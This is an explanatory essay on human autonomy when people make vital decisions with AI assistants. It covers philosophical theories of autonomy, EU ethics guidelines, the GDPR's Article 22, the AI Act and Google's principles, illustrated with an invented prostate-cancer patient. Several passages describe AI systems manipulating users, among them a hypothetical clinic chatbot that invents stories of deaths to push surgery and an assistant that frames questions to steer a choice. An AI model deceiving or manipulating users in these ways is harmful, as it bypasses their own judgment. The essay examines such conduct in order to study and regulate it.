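# Human autonomy and freedom of decision when people decide together with AI

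## Human autonomy and the ways AI enters a decision

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by values and reasons that are their own. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Liberal political theory rests on autonomy, and medical ethicists base informed consent on it. Since the late 2010s, most sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) have included a commitment to protect it. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list respect for human autonomy first among their four principles. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023) argues that such documents often leave the word undefined or use it for quite different things, such as protection from manipulation or control over machines.

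Autonomy matters most in vital decisions, which strongly or irreversibly affect someone's life. Examples include decisions about treatment, liberty, livelihood or family. A decision is joint when a person and an AI system both contribute to the framing, options, reasoning or choice.

In an invented case, doctors have found a small, slow-growing tumour in the prostate of a man of 64. He can have it surgically removed, which may leave him incontinent or impotent, or he can choose monitoring, which means regular tests, and surgery if the tumour grows. Monitoring spares him the side effects of surgery for as long as it lasts, but it brings some worry and some risk that the tests detect a change too late. He can usually switch from monitoring to surgery, but surgery is irreversible. His hospital gives him an AI assistant that can read his medical record, search the research literature, answer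 his questions and book appointments. His choice depends partly on facts he does not know and partly on how much he minds each outcome, which he can judge better than anyone else.

### What makes a desire one's own

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), John Christman sorts the proposed conditions of autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are really theirs. Christman separates basic autonomy, the ordinary standing of an adult who can speak for themselves, from an ideal that few people if any attain. The bar for competency is deliberately low because he thinks a plausible theory must grant basic autonomy to most adults. So the patient does not lose his autonomy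 because he is afraid or finds survival statistics confusing.

Authenticity is harder to define. The most influential approach goes back to *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), which distinguishes between two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or lack some first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that moves someone to act their "will", and the desire for a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, and still want never to take it.

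Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same craving, both of whom give in every time. One hates the craving and fights it. The other has never asked himself which of his desires ought to win. Frankfurt calls such a person a "wanton", and adds that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants. Only the unwilling addict has sided with one of his desires, so he can say that the force that defeats him is not his own.

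Frankfurt was writing about persons and free will, but philosophers adopted his structure as an account of autonomy, in which a desire is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. As Vice (1999) describes Gerald Dworkin's view in *Personal Autonomy*, a person must identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to them. Dworkin added this second condition and called it procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it can be destroyed by psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and "unacceptable social conditioning". Most of the task of defending Dworkin's view is explaining which conditioning is unacceptable and why. Dworkin sets no limit on what a person may endorse, so someone can autonomously wish to be "the kind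 of person who acts at the command of others".

A well-known objection to this approach is that it does not explain what makes the endorsement itself the person's own. Whoever shaped the desire may also have shaped the person's reflection on it, and requiring a third-order endorsement only raises the same question again. It is also unclear what endorsing a desire means. Merely admitting that the desire is part of oneself is too weak a test, since an addict can admit that, but approving of it is too strong, since most people do not much like some of the traits that are thoroughly theirs.

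Christman's answer was to look at how the desire arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman laid down in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted had they attended;
- their lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
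- their reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the patient wants surgery because he watched his brother die of an untreated cancer. If he can reflect honestly on that history and not object to it, the wish is his own. If he wants surgery because a clinic told him frightening stories to get more surgical patients, he would presumably object when he found out.

Alfred Mele noticed that the rationality condition covered only the reflection through which the desire developed, so a person could satisfy it and be quite irrational now. Christman replied in correspondence that he meant to require present rationality too. He also raised another difficulty himself, which is that someone can love playing the piano and hate the way they learned it. His later version asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on it critically in light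 of its history. This is an improvement, but the test is still hypothetical, and what someone would feel may depend on accidents of when and how they reflect. Prunkl still concludes from it that watching what people do with a system is not enough to establish that it manipulates them. That also requires giving them a chance to reflect and then finding out whether they stand by their decisions.

### Options and other people

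So far, the patient's desires could meet every condition even if the patient had no way to act on them. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes autonomy depend partly on a person's circumstances. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* summarises Raz as holding that an autonomous person has shaped their life to a significant extent and so counts as its "part-author". This requires the mental abilities to do it, an adequate number of significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

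Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall adds the supposition that nobody pushed or tricked him. Even if the man's mind is sound, he cannot lead his life on his own terms, because the only choices left to him are trivial. But more options are not always better. People have an interest in being able to bind themselves, as they do when they marry, and some options tempt people down paths they had not wished to take. A patient shown forty treatments, half of them quack cures, would be no better off than one shown three serious ones. Wall also imagines someone who deliberates over several options and picks the best, unaware that it was the only one available. On learning this, he would judge that his choice had lacked something, even though he got what he wanted.

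Raz's third condition already involves other people, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that his account is more deeply relational than readers have appreciated. Relational autonomy is the view that people form and sustain their autonomy through relationships and social conditions rather than by isolating themselves from influence. The view grew out of feminist criticism of the self-sufficient "self-made man". Natalie Stoljar describes causal and constitutive versions of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. On a causal version, parents, teachers and friends help a person acquire the capacity for autonomy, and oppressive surroundings stunt it. On a constitutive version, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for instance, holds that autonomous people have actual power over the choices that direct their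 lives, so a slave lacks autonomy regardless of his state of mind.

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows why the differences between these theories matter. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She has no mixed feelings about any of it. Andrea Westlund points out that on Frankfurt's account the wife is autonomous, since she identifies wholeheartedly with her own deference. Many feminist philosophers reject that conclusion. Some say that no one can autonomously prefer subservience, while others say that autonomy requires a measure of self-respect. Christman worries that this could make autonomy something that only people with approved ways of life can have. Westlund herself holds that a woman can be freely committed to norms that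 subordinate her, as long as she is answerable to others for that commitment.

The same disagreement arises when a trusted AI assistant takes the husband's place, and relying on the assistant does not by itself settle it. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions the "scaffolding" that people need to develop and keep their autonomy, which includes technology as well as human relationships.

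### Freedom of choice and AI independence

Freedom of choice concerns what a person is able to do, while autonomy, in Christman's usage, concerns whether the desires behind their actions are independent and authentic. If a hospital closes its operating theatre, a patient has less freedom, but his wish for surgery is as much his own as before. If every treatment is open to him but a salesman has scared him into one of them, he is free to choose, but the way he came to want that treatment undermines his autonomy. The distinction is less sharp on Raz's account, which includes an adequate range of options in autonomy. Raz's wider usage seems more useful for vital decisions, because a patient with authentic values but no options can decide very little.

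Engineers also describe machines as "autonomous", which causes confusion. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) use "functional autonomy" for a system's capacity to operate without outside control, which bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners all have. Human autonomy requires much more, including the ability to evaluate new goals and reject irrational impulses. A less misleading name for the engineering notion is "AI independence", meaning how much an AI system does without human input.

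Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that growth in the autonomy of AI might undermine human autonomy. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, argues that there is no inherent trade-off. In her example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what he likes. Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, because she delegated the task voluntarily and knew what she was doing. If she had no time and had to ask him, she would depend on John, but people also depend on fire, electricity and one another, and nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. Prunkl instead judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

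Prunkl's argument is sound within the limits she sets. She accepts that independent systems can damage autonomy and that some of the risks may grow as people deploy more of them. She claims only that the damage comes from how people use the systems, from the context, and from the unpredictability of some of them. The patient's case supports her claim. A scheduling program that books his scans for a year without asking may take nothing from him that he cares about, while a page that only displays a list of treatments, and has almost no independence, could mislead him badly.

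### Authenticity and agency

Most of these worries fall under Prunkl's two categories, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own rather than the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options.

She lists three dangers to authenticity. The first is manipulation, roughly the exploitation of weak points in someone's decision-making, often covertly. The second is adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is available. Jon Elster's illustration is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he does not want them. The third is deception, along with the slower shaping of beliefs by the content an algorithm selects. She lists four dangers to agency: the loss of opportunities, the loss of basic freedoms (through mass surveillance, for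 example), the loss of competence in people who routinely hand over their decisions, and paternalism, or overriding someone for their own good. AI can also support both authenticity and agency. It may help a person think through a complicated choice or notice a bias, and it may open new opportunities.

The division helps sort cases, but some fall on both sides of it. A patient who has let software make his medical choices for ten years may have lost the competence to decide, which Prunkl classes as a matter of agency. He may also have trouble telling which of his preferences he started with, which belongs on the other side of the division.

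### Six points at which AI enters

An AI system can shape a decision well before it recommends anything. *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning*, by Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, cites Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens for the old practice of examining automation stage by stage. In the patient's case, there are six points to examine, roughly in order.

Someone or something has to frame the question. When the patient types that he has a prostate tumour and asks what to do, the assistant may treat this as a request for the treatment with the lowest chance of death from this cancer, or for the one that best protects his current quality of life. Both interpretations are reasonable, and they can lead to different answers. If he never notices that the assistant chose one, he may judge his options by a standard he would not have picked.

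No patient reads the whole literature, so the assistant then retrieves some studies, leaves out others and condenses what it retrieved to a screen or two. This summary can be lopsided even if every number in it is correct, for example if it gives three paragraphs to survival after surgery and only a link for incontinence. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues count a person as well-informed when they have enough relevant and neutral information to understand the consequences, and a lopsided summary may not provide that.

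Listing and ranking the options affects both of Prunkl's dimensions. If the list omits radiotherapy, or the possibility of taking a month to think, the patient is unlikely to choose it, so he has less agency even though nobody has forbidden him anything. The order of the list influences his preferences. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013 that people's own ratings of videos shifted towards a recommendation algorithm's output. The experiment shows that a system built to predict what people like can also change what they like, though rating videos is very different from choosing a cancer treatment.

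When the assistant recommends surgery outright, the patient goes from comparing two possible futures to deciding whether to disagree. This can help him, because a good recommendation from a well-informed source is a reason to act, and he may check the grounds for it and find them convincing. He may also defer to the system, adopting its answer simply because the system gave it. Trusting a machine's output too much and no longer checking it is called automation bias.

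A default can affect a decision without recommending anything. Suppose the hospital's software reserves an operating slot for the patient and keeps it unless he cancels. He can still choose either treatment and has learned nothing new about them, but whoever set the default has decided that he will head toward surgery if he does nothing. Before, doing nothing would have given him more time.

Finally, the system may carry out the choice. It can book the operation and send the forms, or it can run the monitoring by ordering each test, reading the result and referring him to a surgeon once a marker passes some threshold. The effect of this delegation on his autonomy depends largely on whether he can revoke it. He can cancel a blood test at any time, but a referral that sets an operation date by default is harder to stop, and he cannot reverse the decision after the operation.

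At the first five points, the patient keeps the final decision, meaning the formal power to accept, change or reject what the system proposes. People disagree mainly about how much that power matters when so much has happened before he uses it. Influence at these points does not necessarily defeat autonomy. A human surgeon also frames the question, picks the evidence, leaves options out and makes a recommendation. If that were enough to make a choice someone else's, hardly anyone who consulted a doctor would have decided for themselves.

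### Deciding with AI and being decided about

AI can also affect the autonomy of people who don't use it themselves but are subject to decisions made with it. In Prunkl's example, a bank uses an automated system to judge loan applications, and its output can seriously narrow what an applicant is able to do with their life. The applicant's values may be entirely their own, and any harm is to their agency. Prunkl also mentions racially biased algorithms that kept people from getting health care. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that such systems, which work from past data about groups, can make decisions that are sensitive to a particular person's capacity to write their own story.

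One person can be in both positions. The patient decides with his AI assistant whether to have surgery, while the hospital may be using another system to rank him and other patients for the next free operating slot.

The difference between the two positions matters when reading any promise of human control. Floridi and Cowls want humans to choose which decisions they delegate to AI and to be able to take them back. Prunkl asks which humans these are, since "users", "operators" and "citizens" would lead to very different demands on a system. If a bank lets a loan officer override each score, it has a human in the loop, someone who can intervene in every decision the system makes. This gives the officer control, but the applicant has none unless they can learn why they were refused and get somebody to reconsider.

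## What the EU guidelines and EU law say about human autonomy

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them to write ethics guidelines. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. The Commission published the guidelines, but the group wrote them, and they are not legally binding.

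The EU also has binding laws on the same matters. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is older than the guidelines, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, is newer. The guidelines cover more kinds of influence than these laws do, but only the laws give people rights they can enforce.

### The 2019 guidelines

The expert group derived four ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and turned these principles into seven requirements for AI systems. Autonomy appears in the rights, the principles and the requirements.

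Under the heading *Freedom of the individual*, the group wrote that "human beings should remain free to make life decisions for themselves". It thought this required freedom from interference, and also action by governments and other organisations to ensure that people at risk of exclusion get equal access to AI's benefits. The group listed threats to mental autonomy alongside coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation, so the right covers both the authenticity of a person's values and their ability to act on them.

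Under the principle of respect for human autonomy, AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Designers should divide work between people and machines in a way that leaves "meaningful opportunity for human choice". According to the summary in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief by the think tank cep, people should keep full self-determination over themselves and oversight over AI.

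The group defined none of its six verbs. Conditioning presumably means training someone's habits through rewards, and herding means moving people as a crowd, for example by telling the prostate patient that most men his age chose surgery. The word "unjustifiably" applies to all six, so some influence that few people would object to is allowed, such as an app that rewards a forgetful patient for taking his pills. But the group did not say what justifies an influence. The justification could be the person's consent, a benefit to them, or merely a law that permits it, and the same app can be justified on one of these grounds but not on another.

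The principle then becomes the requirement of human agency and oversight. On agency, the group wrote that users should have the knowledge and tools to make informed decisions about AI systems and, where possible, to challenge them. Systems should help people choose better "in accordance with their goals". The group warned that some systems influence behaviour through subconscious processes that are hard to detect. On oversight, it distinguished three forms, which the patient's automated monitoring programme can illustrate:

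- With a human in the loop, a nurse would approve each test and each referral to a surgeon.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor how it runs. A hospital team would set the threshold for a referral and watch how often the programme got it wrong.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. The hospital could decline to use the programme for some patients, or make sure that staff can override it.

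The group added that having a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable. It also said that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

All three forms give a human control, but none requires that human to be the patient. Being in command comes closest to self-government because it includes the power not to use the system. In most vital decisions, though, an institution would hold that power, and the patient would benefit only if the institution used it as he would.

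### What the group removed from its draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave individuals more explicit rights. It derived autonomy from human dignity, on the grounds that people are valuable and so should be free to make choices about their own lives, and it named informed consent as the way to put autonomy into practice. Consumers and users of an AI system would have had the right to decide whether to be subject to direct or indirect AI decision-making, to know when they were interacting directly or indirectly with AI, to opt out, and to withdraw.

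The right to know survived best in the final text, under which people have a right to be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, and systems should not present themselves as human. However, the final text no longer includes the word "indirect". A patient whose surgeon privately consulted an AI system has not interacted with it himself, so he would have to rely on a different passage, under which people should be able to demand a suitable explanation when an AI system significantly affects their lives.

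The right to opt out remains, but with conditions. People should be able to deal with a human instead of an AI system where fundamental rights require it. Where an authority scores citizens in a limited area, those citizens should ideally be able to opt out without being disadvantaged.

The final text omits the general right to decide whether to be subject to AI decisions. The group instead pointed to the existing right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which does not cover any decision a person makes on an AI system's advice. The right to withdraw has no counterpart for individuals.

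The final text also drops a similar promise to workers. A footnote in the draft gave them a right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in their workplace, while the final text refers to informing and consulting them and letting them participate. However, the draft's rule that a user may deviate from an AI system's recommendation remains in the form of the power to override.

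The group also softened its wording on influence. In the draft, freedom of the individual required protection from "coercion, surveillance, deception or manipulation". The final version requires *mitigation* of *illegitimate* coercion, *unjustified* surveillance, deception and *unfair* manipulation. Under the draft, a helpful system should also promote the user's preferences and give a central place to the user's wellbeing "as explicitly defined by the user her/himself". That phrase would have ruled out an assistant that optimises for survival without saying so when the patient cares more about continence, and the final text has no wording as exact.

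There was a reasonable case for trimming the rights. A payment system cannot let customers opt out of fraud detection, and a right to refuse every indirect use of AI would affect almost every service in a modern hospital. The draft's autonomy principle mentioned only subordination and coercion. The final text added deception, manipulation, conditioning and herding, which matter more to someone who talks a decision through with an AI assistant. But the final text could have limited the right of refusal to vital decisions instead of dropping it, since the draft had already noted that recommending a song does not raise the same sensitivities as recommending a critical medical treatment.

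### Criticisms of the guidelines

One of the harshest critics was a member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In a newspaper article published the same day as the final guidelines, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He complained that the group had few ethicists and many people from industry. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and described how other members had them turned into a list of mere "critical concerns". The draft supports part of this account with a statement in bold type that the members could not agree on how far the listed uses raised concerns. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world, but he also thought companies would use them to put off real regulation.

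Other critics rejected the draft's central concept. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, which AlgorithmWatch wrote with members of a Swiss research task force, makes this objection in its title. A related worry is that "trustworthy" becomes a label for every good property a system might have, and so cannot help anyone decide what to do when two of those properties conflict. For example, a hospital may want a patient to choose freely and also to live longer. The guidelines include both aims but do not rank them.

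The usual reply to the charge of vagueness is that a document covering every use of AI has to be general. The group made this point in its draft, writing that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning about particular cases. It also produced an assessment list, tested it with organisations during 2019, and released a final version in July 2020. The 2019 list includes questions about whether a system could interfere with users' decision-making in unintended ways and whether its developers have guarded against overreliance. These questions are good, but developers answer them about their own systems and face no consequences for bad answers.

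The remaining criticism is that nobody can enforce the guidelines. The expert group never claimed that anyone could. It assumed that users of the guidelines already obeyed the law, and said that it did not mean to deter new laws. Metzinger's fear that binding law would be delayed indefinitely proved wrong in this case. Smuha, who had coordinated the group, observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines' seven requirements and describes human agency and oversight as a matter of respecting dignity and personal autonomy. So the guidelines influenced the law, although the parts about control over AI systems carried over much better than the parts about the systems' influence on people.

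### Decisions made solely by machines

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to face decisions based "solely" on automated processing when these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

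European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every automated output. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice decided the SCHUFA case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, the agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

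If SCHUFA had been right, Article 22 would not have protected her against either SCHUFA or the bank. The bank could say that an employee had made the decision, and it did not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA did know, but could say that it had not made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

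The ruling matters for joint decisions because the court based it on what determines the result rather than on who formally decides. If a loan officer can override every score but almost never does, the law can treat the score as the decision. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for this to apply. A lender that rejects nine in ten applicants with poor scores is probably covered, while one that reads each file and gives the score some weight probably is not. The ruling also creates a strange incentive, because an organisation can escape Article 22 by showing that its staff often disagree with the machine, whether or not the staff are right.

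In February 2025 the court added to the duty to explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough, but a complicated formula would not. Knowing how different data would have changed the result is also most useful to her if she wants to contest the decision or apply again.

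Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have rewritten the article as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Defenders of the proposal could answer that the exceptions stayed much the same and that companies needed clarity about them.

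The member states seem to have sided with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council's presidency proposed another revision of the GDPR amendments on 27 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply" and that only the half about the AI Act had a provisional deal. Article 22 still had its original wording at that point.

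### Manipulation, oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It prohibits some practices, regulates "high-risk" systems in detail and requires some others to be transparent. It applies mainly to providers, who develop systems or put them on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals, banks and employers, who use them professionally.

Article 5 contains the prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, beginning with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The ban on manipulation has four elements, and a case must meet all of them:

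- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision;
- the person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a private clinic's chatbot invents stories of men who died while delaying surgery, and a patient has an operation he would otherwise have refused. If he becomes incontinent, the case plausibly meets every condition. If instead the hospital's assistant gives him only true information, but in a summary that plays down incontinence, he might make the same decision and suffer the same harm. It would then be hard to prove that anyone used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

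The requirement of significant harm also makes the ban narrower than a philosopher's idea of manipulation. A system that deceives the patient into choosing the treatment that turns out best for him has still bypassed his judgment, but Article 5 may not apply. The Act's preamble excludes lawful medical treatment and ordinary, legal advertising from the ban. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also exempt lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and supports their ability to evaluate it. This resembles the expert group's idea of influence that respects autonomy. But the Commission uses it only to clarify what the ban doesn't cover, so a system that doesn't fit the description has not necessarily broken the law.

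Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and stop it safely. They must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

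Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means to write the psychological concept of automation bias into law. They point out that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias is partly caused by the setting in which people use a system, such as how much time they have. They also question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the bias itself. The second criticism seems right to me in principle but is hard to act on.

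An inspector can more easily check whether a hospital trained its staff about overreliance than whether a doctor relied too much on a particular AI output.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The annex covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and law enforcement. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. Being informed is much less than the right to decide collectively, which the 2018 draft gave workers. However, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a clause that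 lets member states and collective agreements go further.

Article 86 of the AI Act, as worded in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human made with a system's help.

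*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself gives them no right to have a decision reconsidered. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to explanation will probably have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. That may underrate Article 86, which is more useful than Article 22 of the GDPR when a rejected job applicant may have no claim under Article 22 because a recruiter read the application alongside an AI score.

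A provider can also keep a system out of the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. It makes sense for software that sorts files by date but is more doubtful for software that summarises them, since the summary may determine what the assessor concludes.

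### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

| Rule | What it provides | Applies from |
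|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions, with human intervention and a right to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that one is interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of decisions based on Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described below |
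| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, Annex III uses | Human oversight and duties of deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, regulated products | Human oversight and duties of deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 formally applies already, because it belongs to a part of the Act that the amendment did not postpone. But it concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could plausibly argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. A rejected applicant could also plausibly answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

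A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling unchanged units of that model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore use an old scoring system for years without ever being subject to Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes the system's design.

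The amendment also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to AI systems in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that formal enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026, along with enforcement of the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

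### Advice that breaks no rule

These laws protect authority, information and appeal, but for different people. The deployer's staff get authority over a high-risk system. People affected by a decision get information, as does anyone who talks to a chatbot. People subject to solely automated decisions have the clearest right of appeal and can get a human to intervene.

Only some of these protections apply to the prostate patient when he decides with his assistant. The assistant must disclose that it is an AI system, and it may not manipulate him into serious harm. If it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the oversight rules will apply to it from August 2028, although the Commission may limit some of them where medical device law already gives equal protection. Hospital staff will do the overseeing. Neither Article 86 nor Article 22 lets him contest the decision,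 because the law treats him as the person who made it. Article 86 also excludes systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent to medical treatment, and national law usually requires doctors to explain risks and alternatives. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. A doctor who discusses incontinence properly before the operation can correct a one-sided summary, but by then the patient may have used the assistant for two weeks and made up his mind.

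Suppose that the assistant identifies itself, states only facts, recommends surgery for sensible reasons and reserves an operating slot that the patient can cancel, and he accepts. Apart from any duty to explain the alternatives, it is hard to find a rule that anyone has broken, even if he would have chosen monitoring had the assistant first asked how much he minded each side effect. The 2019 guidelines do cover this problem, since they require a meaningful opportunity for choice and support for the user's own goals, but the binding rules contain no general test of whether a lawful recommendation impaired a person's judgment.

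Lawmakers had some reason to stop there. To regulate accurate advice by its effect on people's choices, an authority would have to judge what they would have chosen without it, and often there is no fact about that. Such regulation would also hold AI systems to a standard that few doctors meet. People who think a patient stays free as long as they can refuse will see little missing from these rules. The rules will seem weaker to those who think the earlier framing can take the choice away, because the law protects the patient's signed consent better than the thinking that led to it.

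## What Google and other AI developers say about human control

EU law does not restrict most accurate advice, so what an assistant does for the prostate patient depends largely on the companies that build it. Google is a useful case because it has published its position since 2018 and makes both AI models and many of the products people use them through. Most of its promises concern people's control over what AI systems do, and only a few address how the systems affect people's judgment.

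### The 2018 principles and the 2019 white paper

In 2018, Google published seven principles for AI and called them "concrete standards" for its research, products and business decisions. Under the fourth, accountability to people, it promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" and said its AI technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". The principles do not mention autonomy. *Google’s new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights*, published in The Conversation, objected that Google had not explained who decides what control is appropriate, or on what basis. The EU expert group's term "unjustifiably" also leaves open who decides and on what basis.

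Google's 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* was more specific. It said that delegating decisions to a machine "is not bad, even in high stakes settings", as long as people have a meaningful choice about doing so and can revise their decision. The second condition is hard to apply to the patient, because he can stop using the assistant whenever he likes but cannot undo an operation. Read strictly, the condition lets him delegate the running of his monitoring programme but not the choice of surgery.

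The white paper does not define a meaningful choice. Google wrote that people should always be able to avoid AI in consumer services, even if they then miss the benefits or cannot take part in certain activities. This standard is easy to meet. A hospital that offers appointments only through its AI assistant would meet it because patients could go to another hospital, but few people would call that a meaningful choice. Google was more cautious about letting organisations switch off their own systems, since turning off a safety monitor could endanger others. It proposed that they first plan a backup and consult the people affected.

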